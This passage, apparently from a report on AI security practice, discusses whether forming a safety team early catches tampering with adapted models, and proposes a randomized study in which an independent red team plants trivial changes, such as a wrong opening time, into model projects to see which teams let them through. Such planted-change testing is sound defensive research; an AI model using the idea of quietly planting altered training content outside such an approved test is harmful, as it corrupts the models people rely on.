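### Early teams against late ones

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI developers that formed safety teams early with those that formed them late. The case for forming a team before training begins therefore rests on reasoning and on experience with ordinary software.

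Comparing companies that formed teams early with other companies wouldn't settle whether the teams reduce the risk, because the early ones are probably careful in other ways and may have more money. A good team may report more tampering than a bad one because it notices more. Real cases are also too rare for a reliable comparison. Suppose an early team cuts a developer's yearly chance of a successful attack from 2% to 1%. Researchers would need roughly 2,300 years of developer records in each group, such as 230 developers over ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard.

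An experiment with harmless planted changes would be much quicker. Researchers could recruit 40 organisations that are about to adapt a model for their own use, and choose 20 at random to each form a safety team before they collect data. The other 20 would each form one just before testing. Both groups would get the same budget and training. An independent red team would try to plant the same kinds of trivial change, such as a wrong opening time, in every project without telling the safety teams when.

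The main result would be the number of organisations that approved a model for release with at least one planted change still in it. The researchers should count organisations rather than individual changes, which may not be independent. If 16 of the 20 late teams and 8 of the 20 early teams let a planted change through, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

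The researchers should also record the cost of each team, the number of false alarms, and how much retraining the late discoveries required. They would have to register their plan and their definition of success before starting, and remove every planted change before any customer used the models. Another group could have no standing team and spend the same money on extra testing at the end. If that group did as well as the early teams, the bank would have good reason to pay for the extra testing instead of a standing team.
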